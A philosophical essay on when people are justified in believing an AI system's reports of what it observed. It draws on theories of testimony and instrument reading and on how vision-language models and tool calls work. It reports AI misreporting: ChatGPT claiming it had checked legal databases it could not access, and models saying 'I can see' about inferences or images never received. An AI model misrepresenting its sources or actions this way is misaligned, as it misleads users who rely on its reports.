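# When it is rational to trust an AI system's reports of what it observed

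## Observation reports and reasons to believe them

An observation report is a statement that a speaker presents as based on something the speaker took in, such as an image, a recording or the output of a program. AI systems now make such reports too. Suppose someone sends a chatbot a photo of a pill bottle and asks when the pills expire. The model replies, "I can see it expires in March." Is the person justified in believing that? Philosophers have long asked the same question about human speakers, under the heading of testimony. The question matters more for AI systems as people rely on them more, and Marchal, Chan and colleagues note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that language models now often replace traditional search.

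The same chatbot can also explain what ibuprofen does to a fever. That answer comes from the text it was trained on, and anyone can check it in a pharmacy handbook. The month stamped on this particular bottle is almost certainly not in any training text, so if the chatbot reports it correctly and not by a lucky guess, it got the month from the photograph.

Four conditions must hold before the person can accept the reply as it stands. The input, here the photograph, must reach the model. The report must depend on that input, so that if the bottle had shown a different month, the model would have reported a different month. The report must be accurate. It must also be truthful about its source, so that the model presents as seen only what it saw, not what it inferred or remembered.

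Any of these can fail while the other three hold. For example, only accuracy fails if glare on the label makes the model misread "MAY" as "MAR". The model received the photograph, its answer depended on the print (it would have answered differently if the label had said "DEC"), and "I can see" fairly describes where the answer came from.

As an example of a failure of dependence, suppose the person typed, "I think these are good until March, can you check?" The model ignores the picture, takes the month from the question and answers, "Going by what you told me, March." The bottle does expire in March, and the model said where it got the month. But it would have given the same answer if the bottle had been stamped August.

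A model can misreport the source of its answer even when the answer is right and comes from the picture. Say the photograph shows only the date the pharmacy filled the bottle, last March. The model adds a year, because pharmacies commonly date pills that way, and writes that it can see the expiry date. This pharmacy may date pills differently, and by writing "I can see", the model hides its inference from the user, who might know that.

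Arrival is hard to isolate because a report cannot vary with a picture that never arrived. But arrival can fail on its own if the app attaches the wrong file, such as an older photograph of the same bottle. The model then reads the expiry date correctly and reports it truthfully, even though it never received today's picture. The mistake is harmless if the person wanted the expiry date, but it could mislead someone who asked how many pills are left.

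Outside such simple examples, the failures usually occur together. A reply that begins "I can see" presents the picture as its source, so if the answer didn't depend on the picture, the claim to have seen it is false as well. In the extreme case, called a mirage, the model confidently describes an image it never received.

### How pictures and program outputs reach a model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It typically has three parts, according to *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026): a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each into a list of numbers. It then refines each list in the light of the others, so that the result carries both local detail and the layout of the whole, as *From Pixels to Prompts*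 (2026) describes. The refined lists are "visual tokens". In Google's Gemma 3, to take the figures in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 4,096 patches, which averaging reduces to 256 tokens, so each token stands for a square 56 pixels on a side. The projector converts these tokens into the form in which the language model handles words, and the language model then writes its answer piece by piece. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, gives the rule: each new piece of text depends on the image (v), the prompt (u) and everything the model has written so far (r₁, r₂ and so on). The probability of a whole report is the product of the steps:

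P(r | v, u) = P(r₁ | v, u) × P(r₂ | v, u, r₁) × P(r₃ | v, u, r₁, r₂) × …

The output depends on the picture, the prompt, and the words already written, and the rule doesn't specify how much the picture counts. If v is faint or missing, the same calculation can still produce a fluent sentence from the other two.

An agent is a model that works through tools, such as a search engine or a shell that runs programs, but does not run them itself. In the loop described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a Claude model writes a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. In the weather example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a model asked about Paris requests a weather tool with "Paris" as the location. The application runs the tool, gets back 25 degrees Celsius, and sends that figure to the model along with the original question.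 The model then writes that the weather in Paris today is 25C. It never receives the tool's code, only a description of the tool and whatever the application returned. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the application can flag the result as an error if the operation fails. So an agent "observes" what somebody's software put into the conversation, and its sentence about the result is one more prediction, which can match the result or misstate it.

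An AI system can also report an observation when no tool ran. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether some court cases were real, and it answered that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT had no way to consult a database. The cases did not exist, and the lawyer and a colleague were fined for citing them in court.

### Testimony, justification, entitlement, defeater

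In philosophy, testimony is telling someone that something is so, whether in a remark about the rain or a statement under oath. Philosophers disagree about what conditions the speaker must meet. C. A. J. Coady's definition, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, requires the speaker to have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. Jennifer Lackey also recognises a kind of testimony that depends on the hearer, who must reasonably take the communication as conveying the information.

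Philosophers still disagree about whether a chatbot's output counts as testimony. Magnus finds that it resembles testimony more than any other familiar source of knowledge, but holds that chatbots lack beliefs in the usual sense and so cannot be knowledgeable or sincere. Ori Freiman places AI testimony between persons and technological objects, as Weng Hong (2026) reports in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*. One can also treat trust in the output as instrument-based belief, the kind a driver forms by relying on a gauge.

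*Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a working definition on which a belief is justified, roughly, when it is strongly tied to the truth by evidence, reasons, or a way of forming beliefs that indicates it is true. A justified belief can still be false, as when someone carefully reads a misprinted label and believes what it says.

Entitlement is a right to hold a belief without needing to have or state reasons for it. The usual example is perception. A child who sees a bright screen is entitled to believe that there is a bright screen ahead, even if the child can't argue that eyesight is reliable. Fred Dretske, whose account opens the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, held that people with such rights have no duty to reason their way to the belief. The encyclopedia compares these rights to the right to vote, which citizens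 of age have without earning it or even knowing about it.

A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of spooning from a bowl marked "sugar", then tasting the coffee and learning that the bowl held salt. In the pill bottle case, a defeater can work in two ways. Finding "AUG" on the bottle is a reason to think the reply is false. A notice that the upload failed removes the reason to believe the model about the month, without showing whether the reply is true.

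If the upload failed and nobody noticed, many philosophers would say that the belief is still justified but is not knowledge. They usually compare this to Alvin Goldman's story of Henry, who drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. Henry has no reason to be suspicious, and he is right that it is a barn, but only by luck.

### Six answers to what justifies the hearer

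Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot all rest on more testimony. The view goes back to David Hume. Global reductionists look for reasons to think that testimony in general tends to be true, so the hearer can infer that this report is probably true too. Local reductionists look for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. For the pill bottle, the reason might be that the person checked the model's readings of a dozen earlier labels and found them correct.

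Non-reductionists, who draw on Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer needs no positive reasons to believe what a speaker says, provided there is no defeater. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, formulates this as an "Acceptance Principle", which entitles people to accept anything they understand that a speaker presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Tyler Burge grounds this principle in the nature of reason.

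On Lackey's hybrid view, the hearer needs enough positive reasons that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. Elizabeth Fricker has defended another hybrid view, which requires reasons from adults but not from small children.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. With testimony, that process may be the speaker's way of producing reports, the hearer's way of deciding which to believe, or both. On this view, the person with the pill bottle doesn't need to know how often the model reads labels correctly, as long as it usually does.

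On the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone that something is so takes responsibility for its truth, and that assurance is part of what justifies the hearer in believing it. An essay in The Conversation distinguishes this from mere reliance. You are betrayed if a friend carelessly lets your tulips die but only disappointed if a sprinkler fails to come on, and the essay likens ChatGPT to the sprinkler.

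### Why observation reports are a special problem

The hearer usually cannot see what the speaker saw. A person can check a chatbot's claim about ibuprofen against many other sources, but can check its reading of the date on a bottle only by looking at the bottle, and may have no way to check what a camera was pointing at a minute ago. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, advises reviewing and verifying the model's readings of images. That is sound advice, but people who can easily look again often have no need to ask the model.

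Someone holding the bottle can see details that may be missing from the image the model received. According to Anthropic, Claude models process images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels and by default shrink any image above a size limit. Models on the standard tier reduce a 3840 by 2160 pixel picture to 1456 by 819, so a date stamped 20 pixels tall ends up less than 8 pixels tall. A person can zoom in on the original and read the month easily, but the model has only the coarser copy. OpenAI also lists small text and rotated images as weaknesses of its models. Neither company's models receive image metadata, such as the time and place a phone displays beside a photograph. A model that says what day a picture was taken must have got the date from the picture's visible content or the conversation, or guessed.

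A correct answer does not show that anything was observed. Sanford Goldberg illustrates this with a pair of cases, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fred, whom Wilma knows to be highly reliable, tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In the good case, Fred knows this. In the bad case, Fred uncharacteristically makes the story up, but Barney happens to have been there anyway. Everything is the same for Wilma in both cases, and her belief is true in both, yet she seems to have knowledge only in the good case. She could not have found out which case she was in by checking on Barney, since he was at the conference either way.

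A correct answer is stronger evidence that a model used a photograph when the answer is harder to get without it. Suppose the person starts out at even odds on whether the model used the photograph. A model that reads the label gets the expiry month right 95 times in 100, and one that guesses blindly gets it right one time in twelve. If the bottle does expire in March, the reply "March" raises the probability that the model used the photograph from 50% to about 92%. Now suppose the person asks whether the pills are still in date. Most bottles that people photograph are in date, so a model that ignores every picture can answer "yes" each time. When the bottle is in date, that model is always right, while the model that reads labels is right 95 times in 100. The correct answer therefore lowers the probability slightly, from 50% to 49%. A model could answer many such questions correctly without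 using a single photograph.

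## The alien notebook and the default right to believe

The person with the pill bottle knows a little about chatbots and a good deal about pharmacies. Jennifer Lackey devised a case in which the hearer knows nothing about the source. On the way home from work, someone sees aliens from another planet drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and to record that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason either to trust or to doubt the report.

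Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the notebook. *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony* (Malagutti, 2023) explains her reasons using her second version of the case. George meets an alien in a forest who tells him, in what sounds like English, that she had oranges for breakfast. He has no theory of alien psychology. What indicates honesty on Earth may not indicate it on her planet, where the rule might be to say only what is false. She might even be speaking "Twenglish", which sounds like English but uses the word "not" to affirm things. In fact, she speaks English, is reliable and did eat oranges. But George can't tell this apart from the other possibilities, so if he believes her, he is right by luck.

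The case is a problem for non-reductionists because they hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is a defeater. If the finder has no defeater and still shouldn't believe the notebook, the absence of defeaters isn't enough. Lackey argues that Twenglish and lying aliens are only possible defeaters, since the finder has no more evidence that aliens lie than that they are honest. If the mere lack of evidence for their honesty counts as a defeater, then hearers need positive reasons to believe what they are told, as reductionists say.

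Timothy Perrine replied in 2014 that the finder does have a defeater, which comes from knowing both that testimony can go wrong in many ways and that the source is entirely new. He uses two cases, retold by Malagutti, to argue that neither piece of knowledge is a defeater alone. An adult who finds the notebook without seeing who dropped it, and takes it for an ordinary diary, does nothing wrong by believing it. If a four-year-old sees an alien drop it, Perrine thinks the child can believe it too, because small children don't know the many ways testimony goes wrong. But an adult who knows both things ought to have doubts, and a doubt that someone ought to have is a defeater even if the person doesn't have it.

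Malagutti objects that Perrine counts the adult's experience of human speakers against the aliens but not in their favour. If that experience is only about humans, it has no bearing on aliens, and if it is about speakers in general, most of it is reassuring. But the asymmetry seems defensible. Someone who moves to a new country knows that landlords can cheat their tenants, but not how many landlords there do.

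### Reid, Coady and Burge on the default right

The oldest argument for non-reductionism concerns children. Thomas Reid held that human beings are disposed to speak the truth and to believe what others say, and that they also have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. In a passage of 1764 that Graham quotes, Reid imagines that nature had left the hearer's mind "evenly balanced" between belief and disbelief. Nobody would then believe anything they were told without testing it first. Most people could not find reasons for a thousandth of what others tell them, and children could not learn at all. Reid adds that trust is strongest in childhood and that experience reduces it, whereas it would grow as children grow if it came from reasoning and experience.

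Reid's two dispositions depend on each other. A readiness to believe is useful only among speakers who mostly tell the truth, and a child who grew up among liars would have the same readiness and be worse off for it.

C. A. J. Coady argued that it is hopeless to try to establish that testimony in general is reliable before believing anyone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, I may have to rely on Bill to find out whether Alice tells the truth, and on Carly to find out whether Bill does. I then have to return to Alice or rely on a fourth person. I could avoid this by checking the facts myself, but testimony covers history, medicine, biology and much else, and nobody has time to check enough of it. If people had to establish its general reliability first, they would hardly ever be justified in believing what others tell them. Coady's argument does not apply to someone who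 only wants to know whether one friend is reliable about one subject.

Tyler Burge tried to show why the default right exists. His argument, from a 1993 paper called "Content Preservation", has three steps in Graham's summary:

1. Intelligibility is a sign of rationality.
2. Rationality is a sign of truth.
3. So intelligibility is a sign of truth.

The first step assumes that only something with beliefs and intentions, which deals with the world and uses reasons, can produce a meaningful statement. The second assumes that a rational being must perceive, remember, reason and correct its mistakes, so most of its beliefs are true in normal conditions. Each sign can mislead, and a hearer who has a reason to doubt must take it into account. The steps don't mention human beings, and Graham remarks that the source could as well be a Martian or an intelligent blob.

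Burge held that a being's rationality is a sign that it is telling the truth, even though a rational being may have excellent reasons to lie. He argued that one function of reason is to present the truth, whatever the reasoner's private interests. Someone who lies for gain is rational in one respect but goes against this function. A hearer who sees no sign of special interests can therefore presume that the speaker is sincere.

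Hearers don't have to know any of this. Endre Begby, in a review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding*, explains that people accept what they hear instinctively, and that Burge's Acceptance Principle describes their right to do so, not a premise they reason from. Burge also recognised a right to assume that we understand what we seem to understand, which Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, calls the Understanding Principle. Together, the two principles seem to permit the finder to assume that the notebook is written in English rather than Twenglish, that a rational being wrote it, and that what it says is true. Malagutti concludes that Burge's is the only non-reductionist account that can answer Lackey. People who share Lackey's reaction will think that the two principles permit too much.

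### Graham's objections and his alternative

Peter Graham agrees with Burge that the Acceptance Principle is true but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. He has three objections.

Something can have a function and still fail at it most of the time. The mechanism rabbits use to detect danger may send them running more often when there is no danger than when there is. It still keeps rabbits alive, because running from nothing does much less harm than failing to run from a fox. So even if presenting truth to others is a function of reason, it doesn't follow that reason does it reliably.

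Graham's second objection concerns perception, and it matters most for observation reports. People learn much of what they tell each other through perception. Testimony, like memory, yields true beliefs only if the original beliefs were true. Burge therefore needs perception to be necessarily reliable, but he had given up that claim by 2003. He still held that reasoning is a reliable route to truth, but he admitted that perception need not be, even in normal conditions. A speaker's rationality therefore doesn't guarantee that the speaker saw correctly.

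The third objection is that lying may be rational. Someone who believes against the evidence because the belief is comforting is not fully rational. But asserting something is an action, and whether an action is rational depends on practical reasons. David Owens, whom Graham cites, points out that a woman who takes a nap instead of a walk because she wants rest more than fresh air is not irrational. Perhaps a person who weighs the reasons and decides to lie is not irrational either. The function of reason may be to give the reasoner true beliefs, without also being to give them to other people.

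Graham's own account bases the right to believe on how human communication works. The function of an organ or a capacity is the effect that explains why it exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. The capacity to understand and believe people has the function of giving hearers true beliefs, because speakers have told the truth often enough for hearers to benefit, and social norms help to keep speakers truthful. A hearer is entitled to a belief when this capacity is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions, which are those like the ones in which it developed. The hearer keeps this right in abnormal conditions, such as a strange town where every speaker happens to be a liar, provided that the hearer has no reason to suspect it.

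This gives Graham a possible reply to Lackey. The finder saw aliens drop the notebook, and human trust did not develop among aliens, so the finder has reason to think conditions are not normal. Malagutti considers such replies a surrender to reductionism because they rely on background knowledge about speakers.

### Hume, Fricker and the charge of gullibility

Reductionists think that even everyday trust in what people report is justified only by background knowledge. In David Hume's view, which Malagutti pieces together from remarks in an essay on miracles, people rely on witnesses because they have found by experience that reports usually match the facts. If they had found otherwise, they would have no reason to rely on them.

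Elizabeth Fricker's main complaint against non-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. If hearers need no positive reasons to believe testimony, someone who comes across an anonymous blog is entitled to believe it as long as they have no particular reason to doubt it. Fricker thinks this is plainly irresponsible. She also rejects the idea that testimony has a single level of reliability. Your friends are probably very reliable about what music they like and much less reliable about politics. So she thinks hearers should look for reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. Such reasons are often available. For example, if a friend has told you about new pets before, you were able to visit each time and see the animal.

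Small children are the obvious difficulty. When a father tells his daughter that there is milk in the fridge, she believes him, and it seems absurd to say that she shouldn't. But she is too young to have checked his record. Fricker exempts small children to allow for such cases.

Strangers are a harder case for reductionists, since here the hearer is an adult. You arrive in a foreign city and ask someone in the street where your hotel is, and they say it's three blocks down the road. You know nothing about this person and little about whether people there answer such questions honestly, yet it seems fine to believe them. Tim Kenyon replies that the hearer can use the context even without knowing the speaker. Someone who answers at once and points probably knows the street, and has little to gain from sending a tourist the wrong way. Other reductionists appeal to the best explanation, arguing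 that the simplest explanation for the stranger's answer is that it's true.

Critics have also drawn on social psychology, where some studies suggest that people are bad at noticing when a speaker is lying or mistaken. If so, their reasons for trusting a particular speaker are weaker than they suppose. Other researchers dispute the evidence. Even if the critics are right, it is unclear why this should count in favour of believing people by default, since it could equally mean that people have less justification than they think.

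### Does fluent text indicate a rational source?

Suppose the words "I can see it expires in March" come from a vision-language model. A reader understands them at once, so Burge's first step seems to apply. Freiman and Miller (2020) write that, on a standard view in epistemology, only humans can testify, and they propose the term "quasi-testimony" for what devices can do. One difference they noted was that machine assertion was scripted and tied to a context. That was a fair description of a station announcement or a satnav, but it no longer separates machines from people, because a chatbot can discuss the pill bottle, write a poem about it and translate the poem into another language.

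In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. They used a computer to check more cases than a person could, and some philosophers concluded that the theorem rested partly on an experiment. In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Burge argued that a person who understands a computer's printout can know a theorem a priori, that is, without sense experience being part of the justification, much as most people know Pythagoras' theorem without having followed a proof. The computer need not have a mind, because an intelligible printout depends on rational beings, at least those who built the machine and wrote the program.

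Burge later withdrew the claim that such knowledge is a priori. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that he came to see it as a large mistake, because a hearer has to perceive the words first, so the justification is always at least slightly empirical. He still held that the hearer has a right to accept the message, so the argument for trusting a printout can survive, but it doesn't extend easily to the pill bottle. The computer in the four-colour case carried out steps of reasoning that people had designed, and it observed nothing. The model has to get the month from a photograph, so Graham's second objection applies, that even an undoubtedly rational source might have poor eyesight. There are rational beings behind the model too, including the engineers and the millions of people who wrote its training text, but none of them has looked at this bottle.

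Anna-Sara Malmgren, in *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), separates two rights in Burge's theory: the right to rely on one's own understanding and the right to rely on the rationality of the source. Experience can defeat either. Learning that a chatbot wrote a message leaves the first right more or less intact, because the sentence about March is as clear as before. But it weakens the second, because the reader now has another explanation of why the sentence makes sense, which is that a program has learned which words tend to follow which.

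Graham reaches a similar result by different reasoning. People developed their trust in speech among other people, so a message from a model falls outside normal conditions. Someone who doesn't know that a model wrote the message keeps the right to believe it. Graham words the Acceptance Principle to protect hearers who misunderstand what they heard, and this could cover a reader who mistakes a model's output for a person's assertion even though nobody asserted anything. Readers who know that the message came from a model have a reason to think that conditions are not normal. But it would be odd if clearly labelling a chatbot always left its users less able to learn from it. If people come to rely on models routinely and benefit from doing so, conditions that include models might become normal too.

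For a reductionist, whether this user should trust this model's reading of a label depends on what the user knows about how well the model reads labels. Fricker's point about music and politics applies here, since a chatbot that is excellent on ibuprofen may be poor at reading faded print. The reply about strangers giving directions is less helpful. The best explanation of the stranger's answer is that the hotel is there, but a model may output "March" because the label shows it, because the user mentioned it, or because it is a common month in such sentences. Users who check one chatbot's reading by asking another can also fall into a small version of Coady's circle, unless they look at some of the labels themselves.

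### The form of testimony and its standing

A non-reductionist might defend the default right by pointing to the source of the model's words. People wrote most of the training text, many of them were telling the truth, and readers were entitled to believe them. Perhaps that entitlement carries over to the model's output, as it does to the words of a teacher who repeats a textbook.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) opens with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two people on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and starts to impersonate one of the islanders, though it can't observe either island. The octopus could have learned many true things, such as that the east island gets its storms in autumn, if the islanders wrote about it often and corrected each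 other. But it could also send "I can see a ship" in perfect style on a day with no ship.

Reynolds calls a statement answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect whether the statement is made, accepted or withdrawn. A model trained on text can inherit some of this answerability. People corrected errors in medical handbooks, and if those corrections reached the training text and survived training, the model's answers about ibuprofen benefit from them. But changes in the world after training can affect the model's answers only through new input, such as a camera image, a search or a test result. Reynolds compares two occurrences of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". One comes from a calibrated instrument whose logs and standards would expose an error. The other comes from a model that has no access to the sample and gives that number because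 similar numbers are common in such reports. The two sentences mean the same thing and both could be true, but only the first has much support.

Whether models inherit the standing of human testimony therefore depends on what they are reporting. They can inherit some of it when they report general knowledge, but their observation reports inherit only the form. In the training text, "I can see" mostly came from people who were looking at something, which made their words worth believing. A model can learn those words without looking at anything, so any standing its report has must come from the photograph, through a process that works on this occasion.

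Image input gives an AI system a live source of information, and Reynolds expects it to help with some perceptual tasks before it helps with calibrated measurement. To catch its own mistakes, a system also needs a sufficiently independent check that can reveal an error and lead to a better answer. A model that writes a program can get this check by running it and reading the failed test. If a model answers after reading a bottle's label once, it would need to take a second, closer picture or have the user look at the bottle.

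### Public knowledge of errors as a defeater

Most people who use chatbots have heard that chatbots make things up. If this is a defeater, these users have already lost any default right to believe what a chatbot reports, so the dispute about default rights may hardly matter to them.

Background knowledge affects what people believe, even when they don't think about it. In *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, Smith (2023) gives the example of a friend who follows baseball closely and tells you that a player who batted 0.130 last season is now batting 0.350. You are surprised but believe it, because you know that your friend is usually right and that some players do bat 0.350. Smith argues that hearers always use such background knowledge when they form beliefs from testimony, and that they must use it properly for those beliefs to be justified. He leaves open whether they need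 further reasons. Someone who knows that models misread small print, but ignores this when a model reports what small print says, seems to form the belief improperly.

Still, knowing that people sometimes lie doesn't take away our right to believe a stranger's directions. To lose that right, a hearer needs some idea of how often reports of this kind are wrong, which depends on measured error rates, and of whether the errors would be noticeable. A person who didn't get a good look at a label will often hesitate or ask to see it again, and Reid thought we were naturally able to pick up on such signs. But a model's wrong answer can be as fluent as its right one. Magnus argues that chatbots pose a new problem because the strategies people use to judge familiar sources don't carry over well to them.

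General knowledge of model errors is therefore best treated as a partial defeater. It takes away the right to believe an observation report just because the model made it, but other evidence can restore the justification. In Malagutti's example, you wouldn't normally take the word of Sam, a known joker, but you can believe him once you learn that he was attached to an extremely reliable polygraph when he spoke and that it found him truthful. Someone who has heard about models inventing court cases, but has watched this one read a dozen labels correctly, is in a similar position. For informed users, reductionism and non-reductionism require almost the same thing in practice. They still differ on a user who has never heard of the errors and has no good way of knowing about them.

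### What a hybrid view requires

John Greco puts the choice between the two views as a dilemma. If hearers need good inductive evidence, knowledge from testimony is too hard to get, and if they don't, it is too easy. His solution is that hearers need positive reasons when testimony brings new knowledge into a community, but not when people pass on knowledge within it. A model's reading of a bottle that no one else has examined looks like new knowledge, so on Greco's view the user would need positive reasons to believe it.

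Fricker's exemption for children gives a stranger result when a girl asks a tablet what is in the fridge and it answers from a photograph. The exemption made sense when she believed her father about the milk, but it also covers her here, even though the tablet may not be reliable.

Lackey avoids this by placing requirements on both hearer and speaker. She lists six necessary conditions. The hearer must believe on the basis of what the speaker said, be a competent recipient, have no undefeated defeater and have appropriate positive reasons. The testimony must be reliable, and the surroundings must be suitable for receiving reliable reports. In the forest, George meets every condition except having positive reasons, so Lackey can explain the alien case without saying that anything is wrong with the alien.

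The reliability condition applies to the system, which must be reliable for the kind of report in question, such as a report of small print seen in kitchen light. The system doesn't have to believe anything, because Lackey requires only that the statement be reliable. In her example, Bertha correctly reports what she doesn't believe. The condition about surroundings covers the software between the user and the model. If an app attaches the wrong photograph, the user's belief is not justified, even if the user is careful and the model is accurate.

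The user's reasons can be much weaker than a reductionist would demand. It would be enough if the user had compared a few earlier readings with the labels. It might also be enough if the user can see that the right photograph appears in the conversation and that the print in it is large and sharp. The model's statement that it looked carefully would not help, because that is more testimony from the same source.

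One drawback is that users can do everything right and still not be justified, without any sign that something is missing. A model that misreads one label in ten will still read twelve in a row correctly about 28% of the time. A user who has seen twelve correct readings has a decent reason to rely on the model, but can't tell from them whether it is reliable enough for a medicine that is dangerous after its expiry date.

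## The fuel gauge and reading AI as an instrument

A driver who sees from the fuel gauge that her tank is half full has learned this without anyone telling her. The philosopher Alan Millar uses the gauge as an example of an indicator. The amount of fuel causes the needle's position, and the driver recognises what that position means. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, asks whether the beliefs people get from chatbots are formed in the same way. If they are, users may not need Burge's presumption that the words come from a rational being.

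Reading an indicator is a skill. Millar, in *Knowledge and Reasons for Belief*, argues that someone trained to use a thermometer can tell that a patient's temperature is 38 degrees without evidence for a general law about thermometers. The general law could even be false. He imagines a community in which houses of a certain style always belong to police officers. Its members can tell where their police officers live, even though other people live in such houses elsewhere.

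Millar's other example is telling from wet streets that it has rained. This takes some discrimination, because hydrants and street-cleaning vehicles also leave streets wet. People learn to see the difference much as they learn to recognise goldfinches, and they may be unable to list the features they respond to. According to *Knowledge from Perceived Indicators and Background Knowledge*, you therefore recognise two things: that the wetness is of a certain sort, and what wetness of that sort indicates.

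Someone can understand the English in "I can see it expires in March" without having the skill Millar describes. The reader probably can't tell whether "March" came from the label or from the user's own message, because the reply can be identical in both cases. A street, by contrast, looks different after rain than after a burst hydrant.

The abilities Millar describes also depend on the surroundings. In a review of *The Nature and Value of Knowledge*, a 2010 book that Millar co-wrote, Grimm discusses Millar's example of someone who hears bleating and concludes that there are sheep nearby. If goats in the area make the same noise, this person doesn't know that there are sheep, even if there are. Similarly, if a model often produces plausible months without reading the label, its user doesn't know the month from its report, even if the report is correct.

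Millar's account changes less than one might expect if we say instead that the model tells the user the month, which may seem more natural. When the departmental secretary phones to say that a student urgently wants to see him, he knows this because she is highly reliable on such matters and he is attuned to that and to how she talks. This sensitivity, too, comes from experience, in this case of people. But he adds that telling is a practice with rules, in which speakers present themselves as speaking from knowledge. A model's "I can see" at least has the form of such telling, which a needle's position lacks.

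### How much the user must know about the device

According to Freiman's summary of Keith Lehrer's 1995 account, someone who learns something from an instrument must accept that the instrument is trustworthy, have a trustworthy basis for that judgement, and be able to answer objections to it. Lehrer distinguishes instruments that help the senses, such as reading glasses, from those that supply information the senses couldn't get, such as microscopes. Someone wearing glasses only has to trust their own eyes, while someone using a microscope also has to trust the instrument and the theory behind it.

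A chatbot that reads a pill bottle for someone with poor eyesight does the job of a pair of glasses, but the user has to trust it like a microscope because they can't see the print themselves. The obvious objection is that most users can't say how they know the chatbot didn't guess. Freiman complains that Lehrer doesn't specify how much of an instrument's inner workings a user must understand. If users must understand most of them, few drivers know how much fuel they have, because few understand how a fuel gauge works.

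Ernest Sosa (2006) sets a weaker requirement. He thinks we may trust our senses without a rational basis, because evolution gave us reliable senses, but we need some basis for trusting instruments. That basis is inductive. Each correct reading adds support, and after enough of them the user assumes the instrument is reliable.

Freiman objects that Sosa doesn't explain how the user finds out that the readings were correct. This is easy with a fuel gauge, because the pump displays how many litres went in, and a driver whose gauge reads too high will eventually run out of fuel. Drivers get this feedback without looking for it. But someone who takes pills a few months out of date will usually notice nothing, so a user who wants a track record for a chatbot has to collect one deliberately.

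The record also has to be fairly long. A model that misreads one label in twenty has a little under a 5% chance of reading 59 in a row correctly, so a run of 59 is good evidence that the true error rate is lower than that. It takes a run of 299 to get equally good evidence that the error rate is below one in a hundred. These figures assume that the labels are all about equally hard and that the errors are independent, which is optimistic. Few households have 299 pill bottles to check, so most users will have to rely on testimony about somebody else's tests.

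Sanford Goldberg distinguishes instrument-based belief from belief in testimony by who can be at fault. We can assess a speaker as rational or irrational, careful or careless. If a computer gives out something false, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, not the computer. This makes the user's behavior more important. A driver can be negligent in relying on a fuel gauge that has been stuck at half for a week. Goldberg's account also leaves open who is responsible for a model's statement, which matters most when a person has to sign it, as police officers do.

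### Does all testimony depend on instruments?

Sosa also claims that testimony itself presupposes trust in instruments. We have no direct access to what other people perceive or think. We learn it through media, mainly language, and we must trust those media at least implicitly before we can learn anything from anyone. If he is right, it matters much less whether a chatbot is an instrument or a speaker, since its user relies on an instrument either way.

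One objection is that testimony seems to offer more than reliability, because it makes sense to resent a person but not a device, as in the example of the friend and the sprinkler. But resentment is about what speakers owe us, and someone who only wants to know whether the pills are in date may not need the speaker to owe them anything.

We can also use a person as an instrument. In an example of Goldberg's, which Graham (2016) retells in *Testimonial Knowledge*, Susan has learned that her patient Phillip is cheerful whenever the sun shines and never otherwise. He arrives in a good mood and remarks on what a sunny day it is. Susan infers from his mood that it is sunny, and would have done so even if he had talked about football. She is relying on what she already knows about Phillip, not on his statement. So the difference between testimony and instrument reading depends on how the hearer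 uses the words as well as on who or what produced them.

### Bertha and the missing beliefs

Chatbots may have no beliefs at all, but Jennifer Lackey's case of Bertha suggests that this isn't a serious obstacle to learning from them. In Graham's retelling, a brain lesion compels Bertha to lie consistently about wild animals. When she sees a deer she says it was a horse, and vice versa. Her parents take her to a neurosurgeon, Dr Jones, who finds that he can't safely remove the lesion. Instead, without telling anyone, he creates a second one between her perceptions and her beliefs, so that when she sees a deer she now believes it is a horse.

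Bertha still lies. She sees a deer, believes it is a horse, and says she saw a deer. The two faults cancel out, so nearly everything she says about wild animals is true. When she tells Henry there is a deer near the trail, Lackey and Graham think he comes to know it, even though Bertha believes something else.

The case challenges the popular view, held by Burge in 1993, that a hearer can only get knowledge from a speaker, or a chain of speakers, if somebody in the chain has it. Applied to chatbots, this view would let users learn about ibuprofen, because pharmacologists at the far end of the chain know about it. But users couldn't learn the expiry date by taking the model's word for it, because nobody in the chain has looked at the bottle. If Henry can learn from Bertha, the view can't be right. His learning depends on her words varying with the animals, and if a false belief in the middle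 of the chain doesn't stop him, it is hard to see why a missing one should.

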